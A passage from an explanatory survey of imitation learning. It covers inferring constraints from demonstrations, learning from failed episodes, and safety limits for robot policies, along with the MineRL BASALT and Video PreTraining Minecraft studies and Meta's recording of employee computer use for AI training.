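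The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration. If the algorithm could choose any constraint at all, it would forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry prevent this by building up the list slowly:

1. The algorithm considers only simple constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature.
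2. It picks the constraint that removes the most probability and contradicts no demonstration.
3. It recalculates the expected behaviour with that constraint in place and picks another.
4. It stops when the next constraint would bring the expected behaviour only slightly closer to the demonstrations.

They measure closeness by KL divergence. Adding a constraint reduces it by $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the behaviour expected before the addition that the constraint rules out. They usually required a reduction of at least 0.1, so a constraint had to rule out at least 9.5% of that behaviour. They also prove that picking constraints one at a time covers at least 63% of the probability that the best combination of the same size would cover.

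In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with a start and a goal in the bottom corners, the algorithm used 100 demonstrations to recover a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden cells. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. A demonstrator heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm matched the data closely but inferred many false constraints, because so few demonstrations can miss harmless cells by chance. If 10% of normal runs cross a harmless cell, the chance that every demonstration misses it is 35% with ten demonstrations and about 3 in 100,000 with a hundred.

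Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle. The researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It didn't mark every blocked cell, but a path that avoided the marked cells was unlikely to cross the other blocked ones. It also marked three cells that were clear. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle, but probably also added more false constraints.

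### When the assumed goal is wrong

The 60% in the coffee example comes from the reward that the engineer assumed. Suppose the engineer thinks the operator wants the shortest route, but the operator is trying to keep the cup in view of the camera and would cross that part of the table in only 5% of runs, whether or not the laptop was there. There would then be a 60% chance that all ten demonstrations avoided it without any prohibition. The algorithm would still calculate the chance of this as one in ten thousand and report a prohibition. It would drop the prohibition only after a demonstration crossed that part of the table, which would take another 20 demonstrations on average.

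The method used in the walking test is a good remedy. Scobee and Sastry first learned the reward from people crossing the empty floor, then looked for constraints in the walks with the obstacle. A robotics team could similarly record the task with and without the laptop. Whatever else the operator cares about would affect both sets of recordings, so a difference between them would probably be due to the laptop.

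Even with the right goal, the method can't distinguish what the demonstrator isn't allowed to do from what the demonstrator isn't able to do. Scobee and Sastry's driving example counts both a speed limit of 100 km/h and a weak engine's maximum acceleration of 4 m/s² as constraints. By the same logic, an operator who avoids quick wrist rotations because a headset makes them difficult would teach the robot that quick rotations are forbidden.

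A single slip also erases a constraint, since the algorithm can't forbid anything that appears in a demonstration. If a careful operator brushes the forbidden area in 1% of episodes, the chance that 100 demonstrations contain no slip is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

More demonstrations reduce the number of false constraints but make true ones easier to miss. Scobee and Sastry did not handle rules that people occasionally break, leaving them to future work.

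What the robot learns to avoid also depends on the engineer's list of possible constraints. If the list includes positions on the table but not distance from the laptop, the robot will keep avoiding the same spot after someone moves the laptop.

Two later papers relax some of the technical assumptions. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) allow the same command to have different results, and estimate the demonstrator's tolerance for risk along with the constraints. This could help when an operator keeps the arm well away from the laptop because the arm is shaky, since the agent might otherwise mistake the extra margin for part of the forbidden area.

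*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) extends the method to continuous motion by dividing the possible states into a grid. The constraints it inferred for a simulated pendulum transferred well from the grid to the original system. But the pendulum has only two state variables, while ALOHA's two arms have 14 joint and gripper positions. Dividing each position into just ten intervals gives 10¹⁴ cells, even without including the objects on the table.

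### Recording what not to do

A more direct approach is to give the algorithm negative demonstrations, which are episodes that a person has marked as bad. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) adapted inverse reinforcement learning to use them in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*. One part of their objective makes the policy's average features match those of the successful episodes, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does. The other pushes the policy's features away from those of the failed episodes. For each feature $k$, this second part adds a reward weight of

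$$w_k = \frac{\mu_k^\pi - \mu_k^F}{\lambda}$$

where $\mu_k^\pi$ is the feature's average under the policy, $\mu_k^F$ is its average in the failed episodes, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the failures count.

Suppose the cup spends 15% of the time near the laptop under the current policy and 40% in the failed episodes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weight for being near the laptop is −0.5, so the next policy will tend to keep the cup further away. If the robot holds the cup upright 80% of the time in both cases, holding it upright gets no extra weight.

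In *Ergodic imitation*, Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues (2021) write that Shiarlis and colleagues' method learned faster and generalised better than the version without failures. Their own method describes a task by how much time the agent should spend in each region of the state space. They map the time spent in each region during each demonstration, average the maps of the positive demonstrations and subtract those of the negative ones. A controller then plans movements that spend time in each region in proportion to the result.

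Kalinowska and colleagues tested this on recordings from an earlier study in which 24 people tried to swing up and balance a pole on a simulated cart. Each participant had 90 attempts of 30 seconds, in three sets of 30. They used each person's best attempts from the last set as positive demonstrations and unintentional failures from the first set as negative ones.

With three positive and three negative demonstrations from each person, the controller kept the pole up longer than the person had, and longer than a controller trained only on the positive ones. Participant 6, for example, averaged 5.6 seconds. The controller trained on that person's positive demonstrations kept the pole up for less than 5 seconds, but adding the negative ones brought its performance close to that of a controller trained on expert demonstrations.

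The controller could even learn from negative demonstrations alone. After seeing three failed attempts by one of the researchers, it got the pole upright after about 20 seconds. This works because a pole on a cart has a small range of possible states, so ruling out the bad ones leaves little besides the good one. Kalinowska and colleagues say this approach is probably impractical for most tasks, such as folding a shirt, where a robot could not learn the right way from seeing only wrong ones.

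Their table-cleaning test is closer to teleoperated work. A person used a keyboard to move the hand of a simulated Franka arm across a table with an object on it that the arm had to avoid. Each set of demonstrations then guided ten runs from random starting positions:

| Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 positive | Sometimes hit the object |
| 2 negative | Very few collisions, but left much of the table uncleaned |
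| 3 positive and 2 negative | No failures, and a median of 100% of the table cleaned |

Both sets contained five demonstrations, but the mixed set took less time to record because the negative demonstrations lasted only 18 to 25 seconds and the positive ones 40 to 50. The comparison is fair, though ten runs of one simulated task are not much evidence.

A map of time spent gives little weight to brief mistakes. In a 20-second episode, knocking over a cup might take a fifth of a second, or 1% of the time, so subtracting the map would barely mark the mistake. Kalinowska and colleagues suggest that a person demonstrating what to avoid might circle the object repeatedly. That puts a lot of time in the forbidden region, but the person has to stage it, since an ordinary accident wouldn't look like that.

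### Learning from good and bad recordings together

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, developed a method called ContraDICE that learns entirely from existing recordings. Its objective is to choose the policy that minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi \,\|\, d^G) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi \,\|\, d^B)$$

Here $d^\pi$ describes how often the policy takes each action in each state, and $d^G$ and $d^B$ do the same for the good and the bad data. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ. The policy should therefore resemble the good data and differ from the bad, and $\alpha$ sets how much the bad data count.

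Trying to be different from something can make training unstable, because there is often no limit to how different a policy can become. Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective stays convex, meaning that it has no false minima to get stuck in, as long as $\alpha$ is at most 1. The proof is short once the terms are written out:

$$(1-\alpha)\sum d^\pi \ln d^\pi \;-\; \sum d^\pi\left(\ln d^G - \alpha \ln d^B\right)$$

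The second sum is linear in $d^\pi$, and the first is convex if $\alpha$ is at most 1, so in practice the bad data must not be weighted more heavily than the good.

The method also uses a large set of unlabelled recordings. Two classifiers estimate how common each state-action pair is in the good data and in the bad data, compared with a reference set made up of the good and unlabelled recordings. Their answers give each pair a score

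$$\Psi = \ln\frac{d^G}{d^U} - \alpha\ln\frac{d^B}{d^U}$$

where $d^U$ stands for the reference set. Some invented numbers for the coffee task, with $\alpha = 0.5$, show how the score behaves:

| Step | Frequency in good data relative to reference | Frequency in bad data relative to reference | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting the cup | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Steering around the laptop | 5 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
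| Passing over the laptop | 0.1 | 5 | −3.1 |

Lifting the cup is neutral because it happens equally often in all the data. The policy still learns to do it, since the algorithm also uses the later scores that each action leads to. The final step is weighted behaviour cloning, which gives very small weights to recorded actions with poor long-run scores.

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on simulated walking robots, a simulated hand and a simulated kitchen, using 18 combinations of data. For the walking robots, each combination had one good episode, ten bad ones and an unlabelled set that included 30 more expert episodes. ContraDICE averaged 94.1 across all 18 combinations, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100. Without the bad episodes, it scored 78.8. Two other methods that use bad data scored 19.5 and 9.2, so having such data does not guarantee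 an improvement.

The benefit of the bad episodes varied a lot. They raised the score from 34.5 to 92.1 in one version of a task where the hand moves a ball, but only from 104.7 to 105.0 in one version of the door-opening task, because the policy there was already about as good as the expert.

These scores measure how well the policy does the task, and "bad" here means unskilled. The bad episodes for the walking robots came from random or mediocre policies. For the hand, some apparently came from human demonstrations, which were less skilled than the trained expert's. None of the 18 combinations contains anything like a shortcut over the laptop, which would help with the task but break a rule. The results are good evidence that contrasting examples improve skill, but much weaker evidence that a policy will respect a prohibition. Testing that would require counting violations, as the cleaning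 test did.

### Correct steps in failed episodes

Most actions in a failed episode are usually correct. For example, in a 20-second episode recorded at 50 actions a second, a robot might grasp, lift and carry a cup correctly for 18 seconds, then tip it over in the last two. 900 of the 1,000 recorded actions are then correct. A method that lowers the probability of every action in the episode will also make the robot less likely to grasp the cup.

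Successful episodes can offset the penalty that failed episodes put on useful actions. Suppose 40 successes and 10 failures share the same grasp, and each failure counts as much against an action as a success counts for it. The grasp then has a net weight of +30, while the tipping motion, which occurs only in the failures, has a weight of −10. With 40 failures instead of 10, the grasp's net weight would be zero, and training would not teach the policy to use it.

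Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, proposes a way to work out which steps matter. This doctoral dissertation deals with treatment decisions in hospitals and students' choices in a tutoring program, where some recorded cases end well and others badly. Islam doesn't look for a single moment at which an episode went wrong. Instead, his method, called CCHAL, scores every step by how differently successful and failed episodes proceeded from similar situations:

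1. For each recorded step, it finds the 15 most similar situations in the successful episodes and the 15 most similar in the failed ones.
2. It counts which actions people took in each group.
3. It calculates how far the two sets of choices differ, from 0 if they are the same to 1 if they have nothing in common.

In the coffee task, for example, the robot might have moved left after 14 of the 15 similar moments in successful episodes and 3 of the 15 in failed ones. With a small correction that keeps any probability from being zero, the score would be about 0.34. While grasping the cup, the robot would do the same thing in both kinds of episode, so the score would be near 0.

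Comparing failed episodes with successful ones is misleading if the failed episodes were harder from the start. Islam therefore compares patients who recovered with patients who didn't but had a similar risk of septic shock. A robot study could similarly compare failed and successful episodes with equally cluttered tables.

A second calculation divides the credit for an episode's outcome among its steps, giving similar credit to similar actions in similar situations. CCHAL multiplies the two numbers to get a weight for each step, then uses these weights to train the policy on the successful episodes only. It uses the failed episodes only to learn a reward, which it adjusts until the successful episodes score higher than the failed ones. Anything the two groups have in common largely cancels out in that comparison.

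To see what each part contributes, Islam removed them one at a time and measured how well the policy's choices overlapped with the recorded ones, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Data | Full method | Without the step scores | Without failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 0.794 | 0.545 | 0.540 |
| Christiana Care | 0.605 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| MIMIC-III intensive care | 0.890 | 0.769 | 0.776 |
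| Tutoring program | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.623 |

The step scores helped with all three sets of hospital records but not with the tutoring data. Islam attributes the difference to each student making only ten decisions, which left little to distinguish within an episode. Mayo Clinic patients averaged 65 recorded steps, and a robot episode can have hundreds.

The measure only captures agreement with what people did in the past, so it can't show whether patients would have done better. The method's credit calculation also ran once on the whole dataset instead of separately for each test, which may have slightly inflated the results.

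Applying the idea to a robot would take further work. Islam's hospital data describe each patient by 14 measurements, whereas a robot needs a way to tell which camera images show similar situations. The actions in the hospital data come from a short list, while a robot's joint commands are continuous. A fault can also begin long before anyone sees it. If a loose grip at second 5 makes the robot drop a cup at second 15, the method has to detect the loose grip, which a camera may not show.

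### When the instruction doesn't fit the scene

Researchers can use vision-language-action models to test fairly directly whether an agent treats what is absent from its training data as prohibited. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) modifies LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, by changing the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings. Models that succeeded in over 90% of the standard runs could fall to 0% in the modified ones. They still made the grasping motion when an unrelated object replaced the target, and garbled instructions did not change their behavior.

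The training episodes showed the robot grasping only the right object, but this did not teach the models to avoid wrong ones. They continued to grasp when the object was wrong because no episode had shown the robot stopping. The models may also have failed to detect any change, so the test can't show what a policy would do if it detected a hazard.

One remedy is to add examples where the right response is to decline. In *Do What? Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Reject the Impossible*, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of instructions, one that fits the scene and one that mentions something absent from it. The model learned to say what is wrong and, where possible, suggest an alternative. They report that it detected false premises 97.56% better than the baselines and gave 50.78% more successful responses to them.

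Much of this data was partly synthetic. A team can take an existing recording of a table with a mug on it and add the instruction "pick up the banana" and the correct reply, so no operator has to record anything new and nothing gets broken. However, recognising that a banana is missing is easier than refusing to carry coffee over a laptop, which requires the model to recognise that a possible action is a bad idea.

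A spoken refusal is also easier to distinguish from hesitation than one demonstrated by teleoperation. An operator could respond to an impossible instruction by keeping the robot still, but the recording would look much like a pause for thought. Training on too many such recordings might produce a policy that often fails to move, like the Toyota team's policy that stood in its starting position in 89 of 200 runs. A separate "stop" output would also make refusals distinguishable from hesitation.

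### Writing the prohibition down

*SafeVLA* (2025) relies on explicit rules instead of examples. Engineers define costs for unsafe events, such as collisions, and train a vision-language-action model by reinforcement learning in simulated homes. The general form of the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le b$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward for doing the task, $J_C$ is the expected total cost and $b$ is the most cost that the engineers will accept. A typical algorithm subtracts the cost from the reward with an adjustable weight, which rises while the policy is over the limit and falls when it is under. The policy therefore can't make up for many collisions by doing the task very well, as it could with a small fixed penalty.

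The paper reports that this reduced the cumulative cost of safety violations by 83.58% compared with the best existing method and slightly raised the task success rate. However, a limit on the average cost still permits occasional serious violations if the other runs are clean.

Explicit limits require people to specify the robot's behavior by hand, which demonstrations were meant to avoid. But prohibitions are often easier to write than goals. For example, a few lines of code can detect a collision in a simulator. So it seems sensible to use demonstrations to teach the task and explicit limits for hazards that people can define in advance, although neither covers hazards that nobody thought of.

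### Staging accidents on a real robot

No operator in these experiments deliberately misbehaved with a physical robot. The cart, arms, hands and homes were simulated. Islam's records come from real patients and students, and Scobee and Sastry's volunteers walked around a real obstacle, but neither study involved a robot.

Bad examples are much easier to record in simulation than with real equipment. Recording 50 staged spills of 20 seconds each would take 17 minutes, but with five minutes of cleaning after each real spill, the whole job would take about four and a half hours. Any laptops ruined by the spills would also have to be replaced. Pomerleau objected to deliberate swerving partly because the network would learn to swerve. Marking the episodes as negative solves that problem, but the swerving is still dangerous.

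Using an empty cup and a broken laptop would be safer. But if every bad episode shows an empty cup and every good one shows coffee, a policy could tell them apart by the coffee and ignore the laptop, much as the driving policy relied on the brake light. To prevent this, the team would need to record good episodes with the same props.

Accidental failures do not have to be staged, and teams already produce them whenever an operator is learning the controls or a policy is attempting the task. However, most of these failures are clumsy mistakes. An operator trying to do the job properly will probably never carry coffee over a laptop on purpose, so the most serious violations are the least likely to be recorded.

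## Demonstrations given by keyboard and mouse in games and on computers

An agent that plays a game or works on a computer uses the same keyboard and mouse controls as its operator. A bad run in a game breaks nothing, and an experimenter can start two agents in exactly the same place. People can watch videos of the runs and decide which agent did better. Without the mechanical problems, it is easier to see what demonstrations fail to convey.

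### Minecraft tasks that are hard to score

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 asked teams to build agents for four tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players explore, gather materials and build. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) explain in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that they wanted tasks that a person can describe in a paragraph but that are hard to program a reward function for.

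Minecraft was chosen partly because an agent can do well in simpler games without being told the goal. In many Atari games, a character that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so an agent that merely seeks out new experiences can get a high score. Minecraft players pursue many different goals, so an agent has to learn from people which one to pursue.

The people who recorded the demonstrations received written instructions, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, reproduce:

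| Task | What to do | Stated limits | Average demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a cave and end the game inside it | No digging down from the surface | 60 s |
| Waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic "picture" of it | None | 84 s |
| Animal pen | Build a pen next to a village house, with at least two animals of one type | Don't harm the village | 119 s |
| House | Build a house in the style of the village, then show it from all sides | Don't harm the village | 391 s |

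Harming the village included taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers, but a player could kill extra animals that had wandered into the new pen.

A policy trained only on the recordings never receives these sentences. If the players obeyed, the recordings show them leading wandering cows into the new pen and leaving the villagers' cows alone. The recordings don't show whether the players left the villagers' cows alone because of a rule or because other cows were closer. This is the coffee-and-laptop problem again, except that here the experimenters had written the rule down.

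### Thirteen thousand demonstrations at 55 cents each

Milani and colleagues released 13,928 videos with 361 hours of play. At 20 steps a second, that makes about 26 million observation-action pairs. The 2022 organisers had advertised over 600 hours, but the lower figure comes with a breakdown by task. Twenty contractors earned $20 an hour, and three organisers recorded some episodes themselves. If all the recorded time had cost $20 an hour, the bill would have been

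361 × $20 = $7,220

or about 55 cents for each of the 13,128 episodes. A house would have cost $2.17. This leaves out any paid time between episodes.

The dataset has a reported success rate of 95%, but a recording counts as a success whenever the player ended the episode rather than dying or running out of time. One cave recording counts even though it ended in less than two seconds, probably because of a misclick. A recording of a player who built a good house but destroyed a farm on the way would also count. Milani and colleagues did not check every video by hand.

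Learning when to stop was surprisingly difficult. A 60-second cave episode has 1,200 steps, and the player ends it with a single key press. A policy that never pressed the key would match the player on more than 99.9% of steps and still fail the task. Also, in 67 recordings, the player found a cave, explored it, then left to look for others.

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways that teams handled stopping. One team's agent tended to stop too early, so the team let it stop only when it gave that action a high enough probability. The winning team, KAIROS, wrote a rule that ended the cave task whenever an image classifier classified the agent as inside a cave with high confidence. The team had trained the classifier on about 82,000 human-labelled images.

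### Judging by comparison

Since no program could score the results, people compared them. In 2022, a judge watched two agents attempt a task from the same starting point and chose the better one or declared a draw. The judge also answered specific questions, such as whether the player had harmed the village, and wrote at least 100 characters to justify the choice. A rating system called TrueSkill, which resembles the ratings used in chess, turned the overall choices into a score for each agent. The organisers then put the tasks on a common scale:

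$$\hat x = \frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,1)}$$

$x$ is an agent's rating on a task, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all agents' ratings on that task. The maximum prevents tiny differences from looking large when all the agents behave similarly. The scores are relative, so zero means average for that group of agents, and scores can't be converted into success rates.

Sixty-five judges spent 273 hours on 3,049 usable comparisons. This cost $14,849 ($4.87 per comparison), about twice the $7,220 estimated above for the demonstrations. Using people instead of a program to do the scoring is therefore a significant expense, and a team would have to pay it again for each new round of agents.

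The prohibitions had no fixed weight in the ranking, so a judge could notice that an agent had damaged a farm and still prefer its house. Milani and colleagues expect an agent that acts at random to do badly on every question except the one about harm. An agent that hardly accomplishes anything rarely harms a village, so a low rate of harm is only informative for agents that also do the task.

### How the entries compared with people

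Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these scores for 2022:

| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two expert players | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
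| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The better player outscored the best entry by about as much as the best entry outscored random actions. But both players were researchers on the project, so a casual player might have scored lower.

The winning entry, GoUp, also relied heavily on hand-written instructions. It trained detectors to recognise caves, animals and flat ground, but its agent built houses by following scripts for pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam relied more on the demonstrations. Its agent searched the recordings for the moment most similar to its current situation and copied the player's actions from there. It searched again after 128 steps, or sooner if the two situations became too different.

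Adding preferences to the demonstrations didn't help much. KAIROS returned in 2022 with a method that combined imitation with a reward learned from people's comparisons of videos, and it scored −0.36, slightly below plain cloning. In 2021, another team's learned reward predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time but didn't visibly improve the agent. That team generated its preferences automatically, for example by assuming that human play is always better than the agent's, so its result is weak evidence about real feedback.

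These results are weak evidence of what demonstrations can't teach. Finalists had to be able to retrain all four agents in four days on a single, already old graphics processor. The results are also from 2022, and current agents may do much better. Still, the results show that several hundred hours of mostly competent play were not enough for the methods of the time, even with an exact record of every key press.

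### Video PreTraining: inferring the key presses in other people's videos

All the 2022 teams could start from a model that already knew how to move around in Minecraft. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, had built it at OpenAI from videos that players had posted online. Such videos show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so behaviour cloning can't use them directly. The method supplies the missing actions:

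1. Contractors play the game while software records the screen and every key press and mouse movement.
2. An inverse dynamics model learns from these recordings to infer the action at each moment.
3. The researchers collect about 270,000 hours of online video and filter it down to about 70,000 hours of clean footage.
4. The inverse dynamics model labels this footage with its best guesses at the actions.
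5. A policy learns from the labelled footage by ordinary behaviour cloning.
6. The researchers train the policy further, on demonstrations of a narrower activity or by reinforcement learning.

The second step needs far less data than behaviour cloning because the inverse dynamics model can look ahead. For a video with $T$ frames, the two models estimate

$$p(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

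where $o_t$ is the frame at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. The first model can use all the frames. If the view swings left in the next frame, it can infer that the player moved the mouse left. The policy has only the frames up to the present, so it has to predict what the player wants to do next. Baker and colleagues found the first problem to be about a hundred times more data-efficient. With 1,962 hours of contractor play, the inverse dynamics model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy.

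The contractors earned $20 an hour. The published results used about 4,500 hours of their play, which cost around $90,000, and the project spent about $160,000 on contractors in total, including for data it never used. Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 hours, costing $2,000, would have been enough to train the inverse dynamics model for most of the results, because more than 100 hours brought little or no improvement in a smaller test. Paying contractors to record all 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million at the same wage. Computing was a large expense either way, since training the main policy took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

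### What the videos taught and what they didn't

After training on the videos alone, the policy could chop down trees, swim, hunt and climb. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables (basic workbenches) per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. A skilled player needs about 50 seconds to make one.

The next experiment is more relevant to the value of recording demonstrations on purpose. Baker and colleagues continued training on one of two smaller datasets. One was about 3,000 hours of online video, selected by keywords that suggested the start of a new game. The other was 400 hours of demonstrations, costing about $8,000, in which contractors spent ten minutes at a time building a basic house. The keyword videos raised the rate of making crafting tables by a factor of 2.5, and the house-building demonstrations raised it by a factor of 213. The policy trained on house-building also began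 to make wooden and stone tools.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first policy had already trained on the keyword videos, and the action labels for those videos were guesses. Still, the difference is so large that the contractors' shared goal probably mattered. Online videos mix the goals of thousands of players, so the policy learned what players tend to do but couldn't be told which of those things to do. In preliminary tests, giving it captions of the videos' speech allowed only weak control over what it did.

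Reinforcement learning then produced the project's best-known result. The agent earned rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes to make. Collecting the first item, a log, takes 60 consecutive presses of the attack button, so an agent that pressed it at random half the time would succeed about once in $2^{60}$ tries, or roughly $10^{18}$.

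An agent that started from scratch got almost no reward. One that started from the video-trained policy, after further training on the early-game videos, did as well as people on most of the items:

| Share of episodes with | Agent | People with the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamonds | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

This took around 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or more than 20 years of game time. As with the hammering robot, the training also penalised the agent for moving too far from what it had learned by imitation. Without that penalty, it forgot later skills while practising the first ones, and its progress stalled.

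A program can easily check whether an agent is holding a diamond pickaxe, so the recordings didn't have to specify that goal. They only had to make the agent competent enough to reach it sometimes. BASALT's tasks have no such check. The baseline that cloned the BASALT demonstrations also started from the video-trained model, and it did poorly on these tasks.

### Recorded play between two people

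A recording can include a statement of its goal if one person gives an instruction and another carries it out. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), from DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, used this arrangement in a virtual room full of toys and furniture. One player, the setter, saw a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something in the room", looked around and typed an instruction, which the other player, the solver, had to follow. Both controlled a virtual robot with keyboard and mouse.

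The group recorded 610,608 episodes averaging 55 seconds each. That is about 9,300 hours of play, or about two years of people's time if both players count. The setters produced 320,144 different instructions from prompts based on 24 templates with optional additions. At the wage of BASALT's contractors, two players for 9,300 hours would cost about $370,000, though DeepMind's actual costs may have been quite different.

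Instructions narrow the goal but don't fully specify it. In one episode, the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also by the table. The setter had presumably meant the aeroplane, but the episode counts as a success, so an agent that learns from it learns a reasonable reading of the instruction rather than the intended one.

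The group chose imitation as a first stage because human feedback is of little use to an agent that rarely succeeds. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a judge has to watch about 1,000 attempts to see one success. Imitation raises the success rate enough for the judge's approval and disapproval to be informative. The group also found that agents behaved better when, besides imitating recorded actions, they practised with a second learned agent in the human's place and were rewarded for behaving like the recorded people.

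DeepMind's follow-up, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), moved the agents to a house with several rooms and kept the same order of training. It also says that people are more willing to keep interacting with an agent that shows some basic intelligence. It leaves learning from rewards for later work.

### Recording people at work

Developers now apply the same idea to ordinary software. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to provide an open foundation for computer-use agents. It includes AgentNet, a dataset of recorded human computer use, and the tool for recording it. The project was led from the University of Hong Kong, with Moonshot AI and several other universities.

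Companies can also record their own staff. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that a tool called the Model Capability Initiative would capture their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. The tool runs on a list of work applications and websites, according to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*, which relays a Reuters report. Meta wanted examples of tasks its models still did badly, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson said the company would use the data only to train models and had safeguards for sensitive content.

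Recording employees at their normal jobs costs almost nothing in extra wages, and it shows real work instead of exercises that a researcher invented. But the recordings have no written task descriptions and no key press that marks the end of a task. Even for BASALT, where every episode had one stated goal, Milani and colleagues had trouble working out where some episodes began and ended, because the software cut the recordings into five-minute files. Someone who wants to train an agent on office recordings has to divide them into tasks and guess what each one was for, though the lack of clear tasks may not matter much for learning how to operate a dropdown menu.

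The main drawback so far has been resistance from staff. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* reports that employees asked how to opt out and at first could not. Meta's plans probably added to the resistance. The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* reports that the company expected agents to do most of the work eventually and planned to cut a tenth of its workforce from 20 May. The same article cites the legal scholar Valerio De Stefano, who thinks such monitoring would probably break the EU's data protection law.

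More than 1,500 workers signed a petition. By early June, Meta had told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Three weeks later, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Meta was looking into security concerns about the tool and would pause the programme for an unknown length of time.

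News Ghana mentions a report that OpenAI had asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from earlier jobs, after removing anything confidential. The contractors have to judge what a former employer would consider confidential. The files show the result of the work but none of the steps, so they aren't demonstrations in the sense used here.

### Missing reasons and private information

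Even a perfect recording of someone's clicks doesn't show why they made them. Suppose an employee rejects an invoice because a colleague phoned to say that the goods never arrived. The recording shows only an ordinary invoice and a click on "reject". This hidden-information problem may be worse in an office than at a workbench, because so much of what office workers know about their work comes from conversations.

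Spoken commentary could supply some of the reasons for a player's actions. BASALT's contractors had answered an advertisement for people to describe their experience aloud while they played Minecraft. But Milani and colleagues didn't ask for commentary for BASALT, and they withheld any that the software recorded. It would have been interesting to know whether a comment such as "I'm leaving these cows because they belong to the village" helps an agent learn the rule.

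Mistakes on a computer can also be permanent, even though nothing physical breaks. An experimenter can reload a Minecraft world after an agent wrecks a village, but can't unsend an email to a customer. Letting an agent practise, or recording deliberate mistakes as negative demonstrations, is only safe in a copy of the software with invented accounts. Somebody has to build that copy, and it may differ from the real software.

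Privacy was easy to protect in Minecraft because OpenAI's recorder captured only what happened in the game and identified contractors by random names such as "grumpy-amethyst-chipmunk". Baker and colleagues could think of only far-fetched risks, such as a contractor spelling out their own name in blocks. A work screen, however, can show passwords, salaries and messages from people who never agreed to the recording. A company can filter these out, but sometimes they are what the employee was responding to, and an agent can't learn how to answer a complaint it can't see.

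## Trials on working robots with expert takeovers and outcome labels

Operators who record demonstrations in advance have to guess where the policy will go wrong. Once the policy is running, they can see where it fails and show it what to do there. Labelling states afterwards, as DAgger requires, is awkward for a teleoperator, so in a variant called human-gated DAgger the operator takes control instead:

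1. Operators record ordinary demonstrations, and the team trains a first policy on them.
2. The policy runs while an operator watches.
3. When the operator sees a mistake, or sees one coming, they take over, and the computer records their commands.
4. Once the robot is back on track, the operator hands control back to the policy.
5. The team trains the policy on the corrections as well and returns to step 2.

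The recoveries that Pomerleau had to manufacture now come from the policy's own mistakes.

### Taking hold of a moving robot

Ordinary leader arms make step 3 difficult. They stay where the operator left them while the policy moves the robot, so a sudden takeover would make the robot lurch towards their old position. *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025) solved this for a two-armed mobile robot by putting motors in the leader arms. The motors make the leader arms copy the robot while the policy runs, so the operator can take hold of them at any moment and start from the robot's current posture.

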